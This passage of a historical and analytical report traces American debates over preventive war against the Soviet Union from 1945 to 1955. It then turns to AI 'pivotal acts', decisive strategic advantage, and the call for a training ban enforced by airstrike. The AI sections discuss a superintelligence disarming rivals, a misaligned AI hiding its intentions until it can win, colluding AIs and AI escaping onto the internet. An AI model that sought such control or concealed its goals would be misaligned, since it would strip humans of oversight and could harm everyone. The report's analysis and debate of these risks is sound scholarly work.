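The first objection was military and closely matched the Harmon Report's findings. The United States could attack only with atomic weapons. These could do great damage, but the Soviet leaders would probably not give in, and their armies could still take most or all of Europe and Asia. The war would then be long and would destroy the free institutions of Western Europe that the Americans wanted to protect.

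The group's next objection was that knowing they had started the war with a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" for Americans. Most would probably support the war once it had begun, but many would find the attack repugnant and doubt that the war was just or that their government had honestly tried to reach a settlement. These views would be even more common abroad, particularly in Western Europe if the Soviets had occupied it and killed the people who spoke out against them.

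These doubts led to a third objection, that a country that had started the war in this way would find it hard to build a satisfactory international order afterwards. Military victory would also do little to help it win the argument with communism.

The order of the passage matters for the dispute among historians. The group gave the military objection first, then introduced the moral and political ones with the words "apart from this". It wrote that "these considerations" were no less weighty for being imponderable, and that they ruled out an attack. The most natural reading is that the group thought the moral and political objections would have been enough even if the bombers could have been more effective.

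The group defined preventive war broadly, as any attack not provoked by an attack on the United States or its allies. That would include pre-emption, but the group made an exception for a Soviet blow that was "on its way or about to be delivered", and wanted American forces ready to hit first in that case. It therefore rejected preventive war in the sense used here but kept the option of pre-emption.

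NSC 68 also touched on the ultimatum, which Russell had preferred to an outright strike. It said the United States was not prepared to threaten to use its atomic superiority to force the Soviet Union into acceptable agreements. It presented this as a political fact, without argument, but elsewhere it gave a reason to expect such a threat to fail. Effective control of atomic energy would have required the Soviet Union to open itself to outsiders so thoroughly that its political system would have had to change, and no Soviet government would agree to that. In the ultimatum formula, this means that Nitze's group put r, the chance of refusal, very high.

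Kennan's planning staff had already considered who would govern a defeated Russia. Its August 1948 paper on American aims in a war with the Soviet Union, NSC 20/1, advised the government to assume that it could not occupy and administer the whole country, because the territory and population were too large and the language and customs too different. The United States would have to deal with some Russian authority after the war, whether or not it liked that authority. This was a problem for anyone who wanted a war to establish international control. If the Americans could not occupy the country, they would have to rely on its next government to keep its promises, which was the commitment problem the war was meant to solve.

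### The build-up as an alternative

Nitze's group shared the fear behind the calls for war, that the balance was moving against the United States. It named 1954 as the year when Soviet atomic weapons might create a "disastrous situation" if American programmes did not change. It also warned that the build-up itself carried a risk of war, which would grow the longer the government delayed.

Unlike the advocates of preventive war, NSC 68 argued that the United States and its allies could postpone the danger by arming quickly, and that the Soviet system might change in the time they gained. The economic figures supported this. In 1949 the Americans spent about 6 per cent of a national product of $255 billion on their armed forces (about $15 billion). The Soviets spent about 14 per cent of $65 billion (about $9 billion), though they got more fighting power for each dollar. In an emergency the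 Americans could put half of their much larger economy into defence, investment and foreign aid, as they had in the Second World War. The Soviets were already using 40 per cent of theirs for arms and investment and could raise that only to about 50 per cent.

In this version of the strike condition, force has to be better than an alternative. The build-up had a cost, K, in higher taxes and lower spending elsewhere, but the group expected it to reduce the danger without starting the war everyone feared. Whether it would reduce the danger enough was a guess, and the group had an interest in that guess because it was writing to persuade the president to spend more. Setting the build-up beside isolation and war made it look moderate. The passage on war is short, and the group may have included it partly to dismiss an option that nobody in the government was formally proposing.

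### The public refusal of 1950

After Matthews called for a willingness to start a war in a speech on 25 August 1950, the State Department announced that it had not cleared the speech and that he had not expressed American policy. The timing was particularly bad because the United States was leading a United Nations force in Korea whose whole justification was that North Korea had attacked first.

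In a broadcast on Korea on 1 September, Truman said, "We do not believe in aggressive or preventive war," and called such war the weapon of dictators. The Air Force suspended Anderson the same day. Gentile explains that General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, relieved him because Anderson had openly challenged the official policy of containment and had terrified the public. Matthews stayed in his post until the following year, when Truman made him ambassador to Ireland.

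Strategists continued the discussion after the punishment. Brodie soon wrote to Anderson that the affair had put his view before the nation more forcefully than anything else could have.

Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", and that many in the military had favoured preventive war. Gentile warns against relying on such remarks to understand the late 1940s, because he thinks Truman was describing those years in terms of deterrence, which became the basis of policy only later. The war plans of the time aimed at winning a total war by destroying Soviet industry.

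Truman's private notes also show that he did not always find the idea unthinkable. In January 1952, frustrated by the stalled armistice talks in Korea, he drafted an ultimatum to Moscow with a ten-day limit. He wrote that if the Soviets and Chinese did not stop the war, the result would be all-out war and the destruction of Moscow, Leningrad, Peking and other cities. He never sent it, and nothing suggests that he asked anyone to prepare it. The note reflects his temper more than his policy, but it makes it harder to believe that moral revulsion alone held him back.

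### Eisenhower's question

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953 and inherited a much stronger military position. Lack of bombs was no longer a reason to refuse.

Eisenhower's government began by reviewing its options. In May, an advisory group under James Doolittle, a retired Air Force general, suggested considering giving the Soviet Union two years to come to terms and warning it that general war might follow if it did not. That summer, in an exercise called Project Solarium, task forces argued other options before the president. The harshest was "rollback", which meant forcing the Soviets out of Eastern Europe even at a substantial risk of general war. While he listened, Eisenhower pencilled a note: "Global war as a defense of freedom. Almost contradiction in terms." General Andrew Goodpaster, who took part in the exercise, said years later that Eisenhower had been against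 rollback from the start.

On 8 September, less than a month after the Soviet Union tested a bomb with fusion fuel, Eisenhower sent a memorandum to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles. It contains the most serious consideration of preventive war by any American president of the period. Eisenhower wrote that to deter an attack, the United States would have to be ready at every moment to do more damage to the Soviet Union than the Soviet Union could hope to do to it. He thought that if that contest continued indefinitely, its cost would drive the country either to war or to some kind of dictatorship. The government would then have to consider whether "our duty to future generations" required it to start a war at the best moment it could choose.

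Advocates of preventive war usually worried that deterrence would fail, but Eisenhower worried that even if it worked, a free country could not afford to maintain it indefinitely. Powell describes this as a separate cause of war, in which a state fights because arming forever would cost more. This argument for war depends on the cost of arming, K, and fails if K is small enough.

The government reduced K over the following weeks. Its new policy, NSC 162/2, relied heavily on the threat of nuclear retaliation, which was cheaper than large armies. When Eisenhower approved it on 30 October, the National Security Council recorded that the policy did not assume any fixed date for being ready for war. Nitze's group had built its case around the year 1954, but the government no longer expected a crisis in a particular year, so it had less reason to strike before one.

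Eisenhower did not rule out every use of force that autumn. The State Department wanted the policy to include a paragraph ruling out any aggressive use of force against territory in the Soviet bloc, but he said he would personally prefer to remove it. According to the minutes of a National Security Council meeting in June 1954, he also asked whether the United States should now get ready to fight the Soviet Union. He said he had raised the question before and had never meant it as a joke.

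### The answer of 1954–1955

By then he was also giving reasons against it. That month he asked a group of senior officers to imagine that they had destroyed the Soviet Union in a war. "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" he said. He told them there would be no government or communications from the Elbe to Vladivostok, only starvation and disaster, and asked what the civilised world would do about it. In 1948 the difficulty had been that the United States could not occupy so large a country, but now hydrogen bombs might leave too little of it to govern.

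Some in the armed forces also objected. When the Joint Chiefs' study group raised the idea of bringing on a war before the Soviets had enough hydrogen bombs, General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, replied that this was contrary to every principle on which the nation had been founded. Rosenberg's history of American nuclear planning records the exchange.

At a press conference on 11 August 1954, a reporter asked Eisenhower about preventive war. He said the term, if it meant anything, meant a quick police action to prevent a much greater catastrophe later. He said nuclear weapons made this impossible, because even a successful war would leave cities in ruins and many thousands of people dead. "That isn't preventive war; that is war," he said, adding that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed it. Asked whether his objection was only military, he said there were also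 moral and political reasons, but he saw no point in discussing them when the idea was already unthinkable.

In December 1954 the National Security Council's planning staff circulated NSC 5440, a draft of a new statement of basic policy. Under the draft, America and its allies had to "reject the concept of preventive war" (National Security Council, 1954), along with acts meant to provoke war. The Council kept this rejection in the revised version, NSC 5501, which it adopted in January 1955.

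The December draft accepts much of the advocates' argument. The planners saw only two ways to stop the growth of Soviet nuclear power: an agreement that both sides could accept, or large-scale military action. They had little hope of an agreement. They also expected that within about five years the Soviet Union would be able to strike a "crippling blow" at the United States, and that it would push harder for local gains once it had plenty of atomic weapons. They therefore expected the kind of decline in bargaining power that, in Fearon's model, gives a state a reason to fight early. They still wrote that starting a war to stop the growth of Soviet nuclear power was not acceptable to the United States or its major allies.

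The draft accepts the decline partly because the planners thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to start a general war deliberately in the next five years if the West stayed strong and determined. They also thought that even a Soviet Union able to cripple the United States would almost certainly not attack unless it believed it could destroy the American bombers first, so protecting the bombers was essential. The planners' estimate of p, the probability of a later war, was much lower than that of the advocates of preventive war, who considered a later war more likely than not or close to certain. Under most estimates of the harm a strike would cause, the planners' lower probability would have been enough to reject one.

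By then the Soviet Union could devastate America's allies and seriously damage the United States, and a total war would soon threaten the survival of both sides. The planners also warned that Soviet leaders might conclude that the Americans were bent on war and attack first at a time of their own choosing, a danger that the public debate of 1950 had largely ignored. A policy of preventive war would then have caused the war it was meant to prevent, and on worse terms. The planners wanted the government to show by word and conduct that it did not intend to provoke a war.

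Eisenhower's government continued to reject preventive war. In a report from the end of the 1950s, the National Security Council wrote in almost the same words that preventive war was unacceptable to the United States and its major allies. It recommended reducing the threat by other means, such as an arms control agreement with safeguards.

### How historians explain the refusal

Some historians attribute the refusal to Americans' moral aversion to starting a war. The political scientist George Quester gives this aversion considerable weight in *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), and the Office of Net Assessment study calls it "probably" the most important of several explanations. In *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007), Scott Silverstone argues that a widely held norm against preventive war constrained both Truman and Eisenhower. He thinks the norm could constrain even a president who did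 not share it, as long as he believed that the public did and that breaking it would damage American democracy or the country's standing abroad.

The documents support this explanation well for 1950. NSC 68 treats the moral objection as decisive, and Truman stated it in one sentence of his broadcast. But the objection was to striking first, not to killing civilians. The same government had a plan to bomb seventy cities if the Soviet Union attacked, and Harmon's committee weighed the expected deaths without discussing whether causing them would be right.

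Eisenhower's behaviour is harder to explain this way. In September 1953 he thought morality might require a preventive war, since he wrote of a duty to future generations. At his press conference he mentioned moral reasons only when a reporter asked, and said the physical consequences were already enough to rule it out. He may have felt the moral objection strongly and seen no need to argue it, but his documented reasons are the destruction, the cost and the chaos that would follow a victory.

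A second explanation is that the United States lacked the means. This fits the years up to 1950 well, when bombs were scarce and the Soviet army faced little opposition in Europe. Yet American weakness was partly a choice. According to Ojserkis's doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race*, Truman demobilised as fast as he could after 1945. In February 1948 the National Security Council was still working to bring American occupation troops home from Germany. In May 1950, with NSC 68 already written, Truman sent Congress the lowest military budget proposal since the war and asked whether he could cut another half a billion dollars from it. Lack of means explains why an attack would have gone badly, but a government that wanted to use its nuclear monopoly would have built more bombs and kept a larger army.

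The third explanation is that officials trusted containment to work. Kennan had argued that Stalin was more cautious than Hitler, and that the Soviet system would gradually mellow if the West blocked Soviet expansion, which would make war unnecessary. This view won acceptance slowly, according to Van Oudenaren's RAND study *U.S. Leadership Perceptions of the Soviet Problem Since 1945* (1982). In the late 1940s most American leaders expected the rivalry to end fairly soon, either in an agreement or in a victory for one side, and only a few specialists expected a long stalemate. Officials came round to Kennan's view by the mid-1950s, after Stalin had died and both sides had built up large nuclear forces.

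Van Oudenaren treats NSC 68 as the model of the belief that one side would have to win. Nitze's group rejected preventive war in 1950 even though it thought time was on the Soviet side unless the West armed, so confidence that time was on America's side does not explain that refusal. The planners did express such confidence by December 1954, when they thought their strategy offered the best hope of a long armed truce and perhaps, eventually, a peaceful settlement.

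There is little evidence to show which explanation is right for the years of the American nuclear monopoly. No document from that period records Truman considering a preventive war and rejecting it. The shortage of bombs and the rush to demobilise suggest that the idea never got far enough to need a formal answer. In 1950, NSC 68 rejected preventive war on both military and moral grounds, and treated either as sufficient. In 1953 the military objection was at its weakest, and Eisenhower wondered aloud whether he ought to act. He turned against the idea over the next year, probably because the hydrogen bomb made even a one-sided war look pointless, he had a cheaper way to deter the Soviet Union, and a preventive war could have lost America its allies.

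### The influence of the shifting balance

In *A "Wasting Asset"*, a 1988 article on American strategy between 1949 and 1954, Marc Trachtenberg argued that a government can reject preventive war and still act on the fear behind it. He found that officials were preoccupied with when the nuclear balance would shift, and that this affected how much risk they were willing to take.

In his account, the United States went through a dangerous period from 1950 to about 1952. The Soviets had the bomb, the American build-up had only begun, and Washington avoided a showdown because it was not ready for one. This helps explain why Truman did not extend the Korean War to China after Chinese troops entered it. As the new forces became available in late 1952 and 1953, the Americans grew bolder. In May 1953 Eisenhower's National Security Council agreed that, if the armistice talks failed, the United States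 might widen the war and use nuclear weapons. Officials also knew this advantage would not last, because the Soviets would soon have enough bombs to make such threats much more dangerous.

NSC 68 strongly supports the first part of this account. It says that the United States had to accept local defeats or turn them into a general war "for which we are not prepared". It also says that the build-up should not only deter an attack but also regain the initiative and eventually make the Soviet Union withdraw.

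The cause of the build-up is less clear. Ojserkis argues that Truman decided on it between June and September 1950 because of the North Korean attack, which convinced him that Stalin would let an ally use force, and because of the Soviet lead in conventional forces in Europe. Military budgets then nearly tripled in two years. Truman had kept cutting the military budget after receiving NSC 68 in April, which suggests that the shifting atomic balance alone was not enough to move him. But once the war had begun, officials commonly spoke of deadlines. In January 1951 Stuart Symington, who chaired the National Security Resources Board, told Truman that on current trends the Soviets would have complete command of the world situation by 1953, if not 1952.

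The change of president might also explain Trachtenberg's evidence on risk-taking. The United States became bolder at about the same time as it became stronger, but Eisenhower also took office then, having promised voters an end to the war in Korea. He might have threatened to widen the war even if the military balance had stayed the same. But officials often discussed the balance explicitly when they decided how far to go, which supports Trachtenberg's reading.

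The text of NSC 5440 shows a similar split. The planners agreed to reject preventive war, but had not yet agreed on whether the United States should also give up actions that others would regard as provocative, if these would cost it public support. They put brackets around wording they had not agreed on, and the brackets begin immediately after the sentence rejecting preventive war.

By the end of the decade, the National Security Council was describing the nuclear balance as "relative nuclear parity". The United States no longer had an advantage over the Soviet Union to use before it disappeared. When American officials next studied a preventive attack, in the early 1960s, the target they considered was China's nuclear programme.

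## Pivotal acts, or using one powerful AI to stop all the others

A pivotal act is one large action, usually carried out with a powerful AI, that prevents anyone else from building a catastrophic one. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He expects misaligned AI to kill everyone by default, and argues that the first group able to build a powerful AI safely would have to use it to stop all the others. His argument resembles Russell's in the 1940s, since in both, the leader would use a temporary advantage to end the competition.

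### Decisive strategic advantage

Before Yudkowsky set out this argument in full, other writers had described how AI might put one group so far ahead. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) considered what would happen if AI systems could do AI research and design their own successors. A state that began this process a few months before its rivals could end up many generations of technology ahead of them. It might then be able to disarm even nuclear-armed rivals safely. Shulman and Armstrong thought it could keep its monopoly with far fewer deaths than it would have taken for the United States to keep its nuclear monopoly after 1945. They also suggested that such a state might use its advantage to enforce safety rules and "go slow" from then on.

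In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead of this size a decisive strategic advantage. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating the world may be much harder than gaining the ability to destroy an enemy.

Bostrom gave an example of how a modest head start could become decisive. In it, an AI takes a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence, and the leading project starts six months before the next one. People make most of the improvements for the first nine months, then the AI makes most of them itself and progress is much faster. The leader finishes in month twelve, three months before its rival reaches the fast stage. Bostrom thought the leader could use that gap to disable competing projects and make its control permanent. In the six Cold War technologies he examined, the second country was between one month and five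 years behind the first. Almost any of those leads would be enough if the whole process took only days, but probably none would be if it took decades.

His precedent was the atomic monopoly. He suggested that the United States may have had, or been able to get, a decisive advantage after 1945. It could have built up its arsenal and used or threatened a first strike against any country that started a nuclear programme. Or it could have bargained for a world government with a nuclear monopoly and no vetoes, a stronger version of the Baruch Plan.

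Bostrom then asked why a country in that position might hold back when an AI would not. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on his chapter, gives three reasons. People dislike staking everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might not. Human conspirators also have to worry that some of their own group will overthrow the rest, whereas an AI could act as a single unit. Finally, a nuclear attack would have done enormous human, moral and financial harm, but a superintelligence might be able to disarm every other country without killing anyone.

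The third reason fits the American record best, since Eisenhower dwelt on the destruction a war would cause. But it is doubtful that the United States had a decisive advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion led by Katja Grace (2014) about the chapter, one reader thought that a quick attack followed by rapid production of more bombs could have given the United States control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941–1942, and would have survived the loss of a few more cities. The Harmon Report's forecast that even 133 bombs would leave most Soviet industry standing supports the second reader.

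This makes the precedent less reassuring. If the United States could not have dominated the world without unacceptable losses, its restraint is weak evidence of what a government would do if it could. A leader who could disarm everyone else without bloodshed would have fewer reasons to refrain than Truman had.

### The argument for a pivotal act

Yudkowsky defined the term on Arbital, a website that explained ideas about AI alignment. *What are "pivotal acts"?*, an explainer, quotes his definition of a "hypothetical action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". An existential catastrophe makes a large negative difference over the same period. He intended the term only for acts that use powerful AI, but many people now apply it to anything that would greatly delay dangerous AI, which might include an attack by humans on a single laboratory.

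Yudkowsky made the full argument in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what human minds can do. Yudkowsky expects it to lead quickly to superintelligence. He began by arguing that the world can't just decide not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. By his estimate, two years after the leading group becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the strongest groups all held back, he argued, they would only postpone the problem, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped across the whole Earth.

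Only one of these groups has to fail for everyone to die. If five groups each had an independent 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. If each had a 1 per cent chance, the total would be about 5 per cent. Real groups would not fail independently, because they use similar methods and would tend to make the same mistakes. Still, the number of groups matters most when each is fairly likely to fail, and Yudkowsky thinks each is almost certain to fail with current techniques.

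A careful group does not solve this problem by building an AI that is safe but weak. Yudkowsky remarked that a sponge is also very safe, but building one does not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. On this argument, one group has to use its AGI to stop everyone else while only one or a few groups have it.

He also argued that no AI could be powerful enough to do this yet too weak to be dangerous. The careful group's rivals do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as the group itself. If stopping them were easy, people could do it today without AI. The group would therefore have to run a system that could kill everyone but had been designed not to. He compared such a system to a nuclear reactor core, which melts down unless its operators actively maintain it.

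Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs" by having an AI build microscopic machines that spread across the world to find and destroy the chips. He said he did not advocate this, because the machines would have to operate in an extremely complicated environment, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. He used the example because he thought it slightly overstated the power that a pivotal act would require. He also used it to test proposed alignment methods, by asking whether they could align a system capable of shutting down every GPU in the world. He thought most proposals failed because the resulting system would be either too weak or too powerful for the method to control.

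Yudkowsky also had a political reason for his choice of example. He believed every pivotal act he knew of was too extreme for respectable politics, so he wanted an example he could honestly say he did not support. He had said in an earlier discussion that he had another act in mind, but that it was also politically unacceptable. His position is hard to assess because the strike condition requires an estimate of the harm force would do, and nobody can estimate that for an act its proponent will not describe.

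Yudkowsky wrote that he would take an AGI able to perform a pivotal task if it had less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. Accepting such a risk can make sense if extinction is likely anyway. Let p be the chance of extinction if the careful group does nothing, and m the chance that its own AI is misaligned and causes extinction instead. If the act succeeds completely whenever the AI is trustworthy, the group replaces a risk of p with a risk of m, so the act lowers the risk only if m < p. With an m of 0.5, the act would roughly halve the danger if p is close to 1, but would make extinction five times as likely if p is 0.1.

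The group that makes this comparison may also be bad at it. Shulman and Armstrong observed that the competitors who are most optimistic or most cavalier about risk are more likely to take the lead in a race. The winner would therefore tend to underestimate m and be more willing to act when it should not.

### When a careful group could defend itself instead

*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, a later defence of pivotal acts, argues that such an act is necessary only if some weapon favours the attacker over the defender, or the more intelligent side over the side with more resources. It must also be possible to develop and use that weapon cheaply or quietly. Without such a weapon, a large number of reasonably well-aligned AIs could defend everyone else against a hostile one, if they did not collude and the hostile AI was not too far ahead.

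Nuclear weapons favour the attacker, but they need scarce uranium and large industrial plants, which is partly why only nine countries have them. According to the essay, a ban would have had very little hope of working if anyone could have made a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. If AI discovered a weapon that easy to make, the only safe course might be to stop hostile AIs from existing.

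The essay concludes that such a weapon probably exists, because an attacker can choose the most favourable method while a defender has to be ready for all of them. Even if defence had the advantage when the first AGI appeared, new inventions might reverse this within months.

A reader objected that the same reasoning would have predicted an easy Russian victory over Ukraine, since Russia could also choose how to attack. The essay's author was uncertain but suggested that Russia wanted to conquer Ukraine, not annihilate it. An AI that wanted no competitors might have fewer reasons to limit its methods. This makes Ukraine an imperfect test, but the existence of a cheap and decisive weapon is still a guess.

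The essay calls the pivotal act "preemptive", but in this report's sense it is preventive, because it happens before any hostile AI exists. Another reader proposed waiting until an AI had shown it was hostile but had not yet gathered the resources to do much harm. That would be closer to pre-emption, but someone would have to recognise the hostile AI in time, and Yudkowsky expects a misaligned AI to hide its intentions until it is strong enough to win.

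### Critch's objections

The AI researcher Andrew Critch criticised pivotal acts in two posts in 2022, the second titled *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world let every project continue, one of them probably would. But he did not think this meant the first successful group should attack the others. He said he had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted an AI laboratory to shut down its competitors by force, whether by hacking, physical sabotage, propaganda or threats.

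Critch argues that a laboratory planning such an act would cause harm long before carrying it out. Other companies would hear of the plan, for example from departing staff. They would fear for their property, and possibly for their employees' safety if an attack went wrong. They would also have a strong reason to build AGI first, so each would work faster and take more risks.

Attempts to reassure rivals would face Fearon's commitment problem. A laboratory might sincerely promise to destroy only dangerous hardware, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it had a decisive advantage. Its rivals might therefore act first, as the planners of NSC 5440 feared the Soviets would.

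Critch also expected trouble inside the laboratory. It would need to hire people willing to break into other companies' systems and ignore property laws and national borders for what they considered the greater good. Such people might apply the same standard to their employer, so a chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them would leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company. As the staff grew, disagreement would increasingly look like disloyalty. If the group did obtain a powerful AI, it would be under pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could stop it.

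Critch did not test these predictions about how people would behave. The prediction about fear is the most convincing, since it requires only that rivals take the plan seriously. The internal problems depend more on the organisation. Armies and intelligence services employ people who are prepared to sabotage foreign property, most of whom do not turn on their commanders. But those people work under laws and elected governments, and a laboratory planning to attack its competitors would have no legal or government backing.

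His other main objection was that a laboratory does not have to do everything itself. Before reaching AGI, it would probably develop other surprising capabilities. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and those outsiders could help regulate the technology. If such evidence could persuade governments to intervene, a pivotal act would have to be better than what those governments would do.

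Critch thought humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, such as an AI escaping onto the internet or a country recklessly building AGI. But he objected to AI companies planning how to do it.

### A process shared by many institutions

In his second post, Critch distinguished the result of a pivotal act from the way of reaching it. He agreed that the world needed to change course, but he thought several states and companies could each carry out part of the change, in what he called a pivotal process.

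His example was an "AI immune system", in which the internet would become much more secure and a network of devices would use non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. One company might design the devices, and different governments might install them in their own territories. Critch argued that a shared process was safer, because it would not change the whole world at once, and more practical, because it would cause less alarm. He did not claim that humanity would succeed in building the system or that it would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

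Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused to take part. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" in order "to be frank about these things being scary".

Other readers raised practical problems. A device that shut down computers from a distance might have to work much like a missile with a conventional warhead. If a system based in the United States fired at what it mistook for a rogue AI in Russia or China, it could start a war. The detection system would also need to be complex and frequently updated, which would give a superhuman hacker opportunities to disable it.

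Yudkowsky was right that sharing the work does not remove the coercion. Using the devices in a country that had refused them would still be preventive, no matter how many other governments approved. But he did not answer Critch's point about the period before the act, when a plan that governments debate openly gives other laboratories less reason to panic than one that a single company might carry out in secret.

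Some defenders of pivotal acts thought Critch had gone too far by discouraging people from even discussing them. They welcomed the idea of a pivotal process but did not believe gradual improvement would be enough if AGI would destroy the world by default. Sceptics challenged them to name a single pivotal act in the past three billion years. The defenders replied that a rule drawn from ordinary history would offer no protection in an exceptional case. That is true, but they still have to show that AI is such a case and that one actor could control the results of so large an intervention.

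Another criticism was that burning GPUs would achieve little. Most people would regard it as terrorism and turn against anyone worried about AI safety. The authorities would arrest those responsible, factories would make new chips, and AI research would continue. To prevent this, the group would have to keep destroying chips indefinitely, which would in effect make it a world government. American planners in the 1940s faced a similar difficulty with Soviet factories.

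### The debate in 2025 and 2026

*We should think about the pivotal act again*, an essay written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, took up this last criticism. GPT-5 had disappointed many people, and some had begun to think the decisive advance would come from a new method that needed far fewer chips. One project might then leap ahead of everyone else, as Yudkowsky had long expected. The essay argues that people should reconsider pivotal acts but pay more attention to people and power structures, because people can replace hardware.

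Having the AI stop people from making new chips deals with the problem of rebuilding, but it requires the AI to control what people do. The idea then loses one of its main attractions, since an AI that only destroys chips could, in principle, leave people and governments alone.

Some writers would give the leading role to a government. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 series *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage and that the United States and its allies must get it first. Aschenbrenner thinks that only American leadership can realistically produce a system for preventing the spread of dangerous AI. Like Russell in 1945, he wants one side to use its superiority to set rules for everybody, though he does not propose destroying anyone's GPUs.

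In 2022, Critch took comfort that no successful AI laboratory seemed to be planning a pivotal act. The laboratories' public statements in 2026 are consistent with his observation. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), leading laboratories were asking in September for someone else to restrain their competition. OpenAI had just announced an "automated research intern" and had raised serious safety questions about AI that helps build its own successors. Two days later, it revealed that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

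Critch had hoped that surprising demonstrations like these would persuade outsiders. The appeals also suggest that the laboratories would prefer outside rules to stopping each other by force. But Axios noted that the laboratories were making a lot of money from the technology, and quoted a New York legislator who said that technology companies have often called for one thing in public while paying lobbyists to seek the opposite. A company planning a pivotal act would also be unlikely to announce it.

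### Comparison with the atomic monopoly

The United States faced no nuclear-armed rival during its atomic monopoly, but anyone who attempted a pivotal act today would face several nuclear-armed states, some of which might regard the destruction of their datacenters as an act of war. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute, argues that nuclear deterrence, not AGI itself, is still the most important element of the AGI race.

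Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani made a similar case in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. They thought AI might help a country destroy its enemy's nuclear forces, but that the country would find it extremely hard to be nearly certain of success because nobody can rehearse a first strike against the real target. An attack that was 95 per cent effective against 600 warheads would leave 30. Shulman and Armstrong had expected an intelligence explosion to solve this problem, but that assumes an AI many technological generations ahead of the other side's defences. An AI with a smaller lead might be able to destroy chips but still leave its makers' country open to retaliation.

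The choice to act might also belong to a company. Matthews and Anderson answered to an elected government, so in 1950 Truman could disown Matthews's speech and the Air Force could remove Anderson from his post. A company's directors have no comparable authority to decide for everyone else. Other countries might not distinguish the company from its government, so the company could involve its country in a war that no official had approved.

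A pivotal act has an important moral advantage over atomic war in its choice of target. The attack that Harmon's committee studied could have killed millions, whereas a perfectly executed pivotal act might kill nobody. But destroying every GPU would also disable computers used for medicine, science and ordinary business, and people could die as a result. The harm would still probably be far smaller than from bombing seventy cities, as long as nobody retaliated and the AI did only what its makers intended.

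That last condition had no close equivalent in the 1940s. An atomic bomb could fail or miss, but it had no goals of its own. The nearest parallel is the worry among Manhattan Project scientists that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They calculated that this was extremely improbable, so the government never had to decide whether to accept a serious risk of extinction to get the bomb. Shulman and Armstrong conclude that we can learn little from the history of the bomb about whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a global catastrophe.

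## A worldwide ban on large training runs, enforced by airstrike if necessary

In March 2023, nine months after *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky called on governments to stop dangerous AI themselves. He thought nobody knew how to build a powerful AI that does what its makers want, which a pivotal act requires. To enforce a ban, governments would instead need inspectors, and armed forces in case a country defied it.

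An open letter of 29 March 2023 asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) explained why he had not signed it. He thought a six-month pause was better than none, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. Researchers had needed more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He also argued that they would have to succeed on the first attempt, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

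Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down all large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI. They would lower the limit over the years as better algorithms reduced the computing power needed. If the United States went first, it would have to show China that it was not seeking an advantage. He could imagine one exception, for AIs trained only to solve problems in biology, but he would give it up if it complicated matters.

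He wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, the members should fear a war less than a breach of the ban, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He said they should state openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more to them than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed members should be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

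### Yudkowsky's clarifications

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had called for nuclear attacks. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that would not stop. He replied on Twitter that he had not proposed this. The strikes would use conventional weapons, and he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. VICE was wrong about who would use nuclear weapons first, but right that he would accept a risk of nuclear war, because he wanted the members to strike even if the other country threatened to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

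He also explained why the members should announce all this in advance. Suppose Britain, the United States and China come to believe that a large training run could kill everyone, and Russia starts building a large GPU cluster anyway. Russia might expect a threat of nuclear retaliation to make the others back down. If they are determined to strike, Russia's mistake could lead to nuclear war. Yudkowsky pointed out that the three countries should make their intentions clear even if they were wrong about AI, because the danger of a miscalculation would be the same.

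He claimed that both world wars started because countries were unclear about what they would fight over. This is too simple. Britain publicly promised to defend Poland in March 1939, and Hitler invaded five months later. A warning prevents a war only if the other side believes it and would rather give way than fight.

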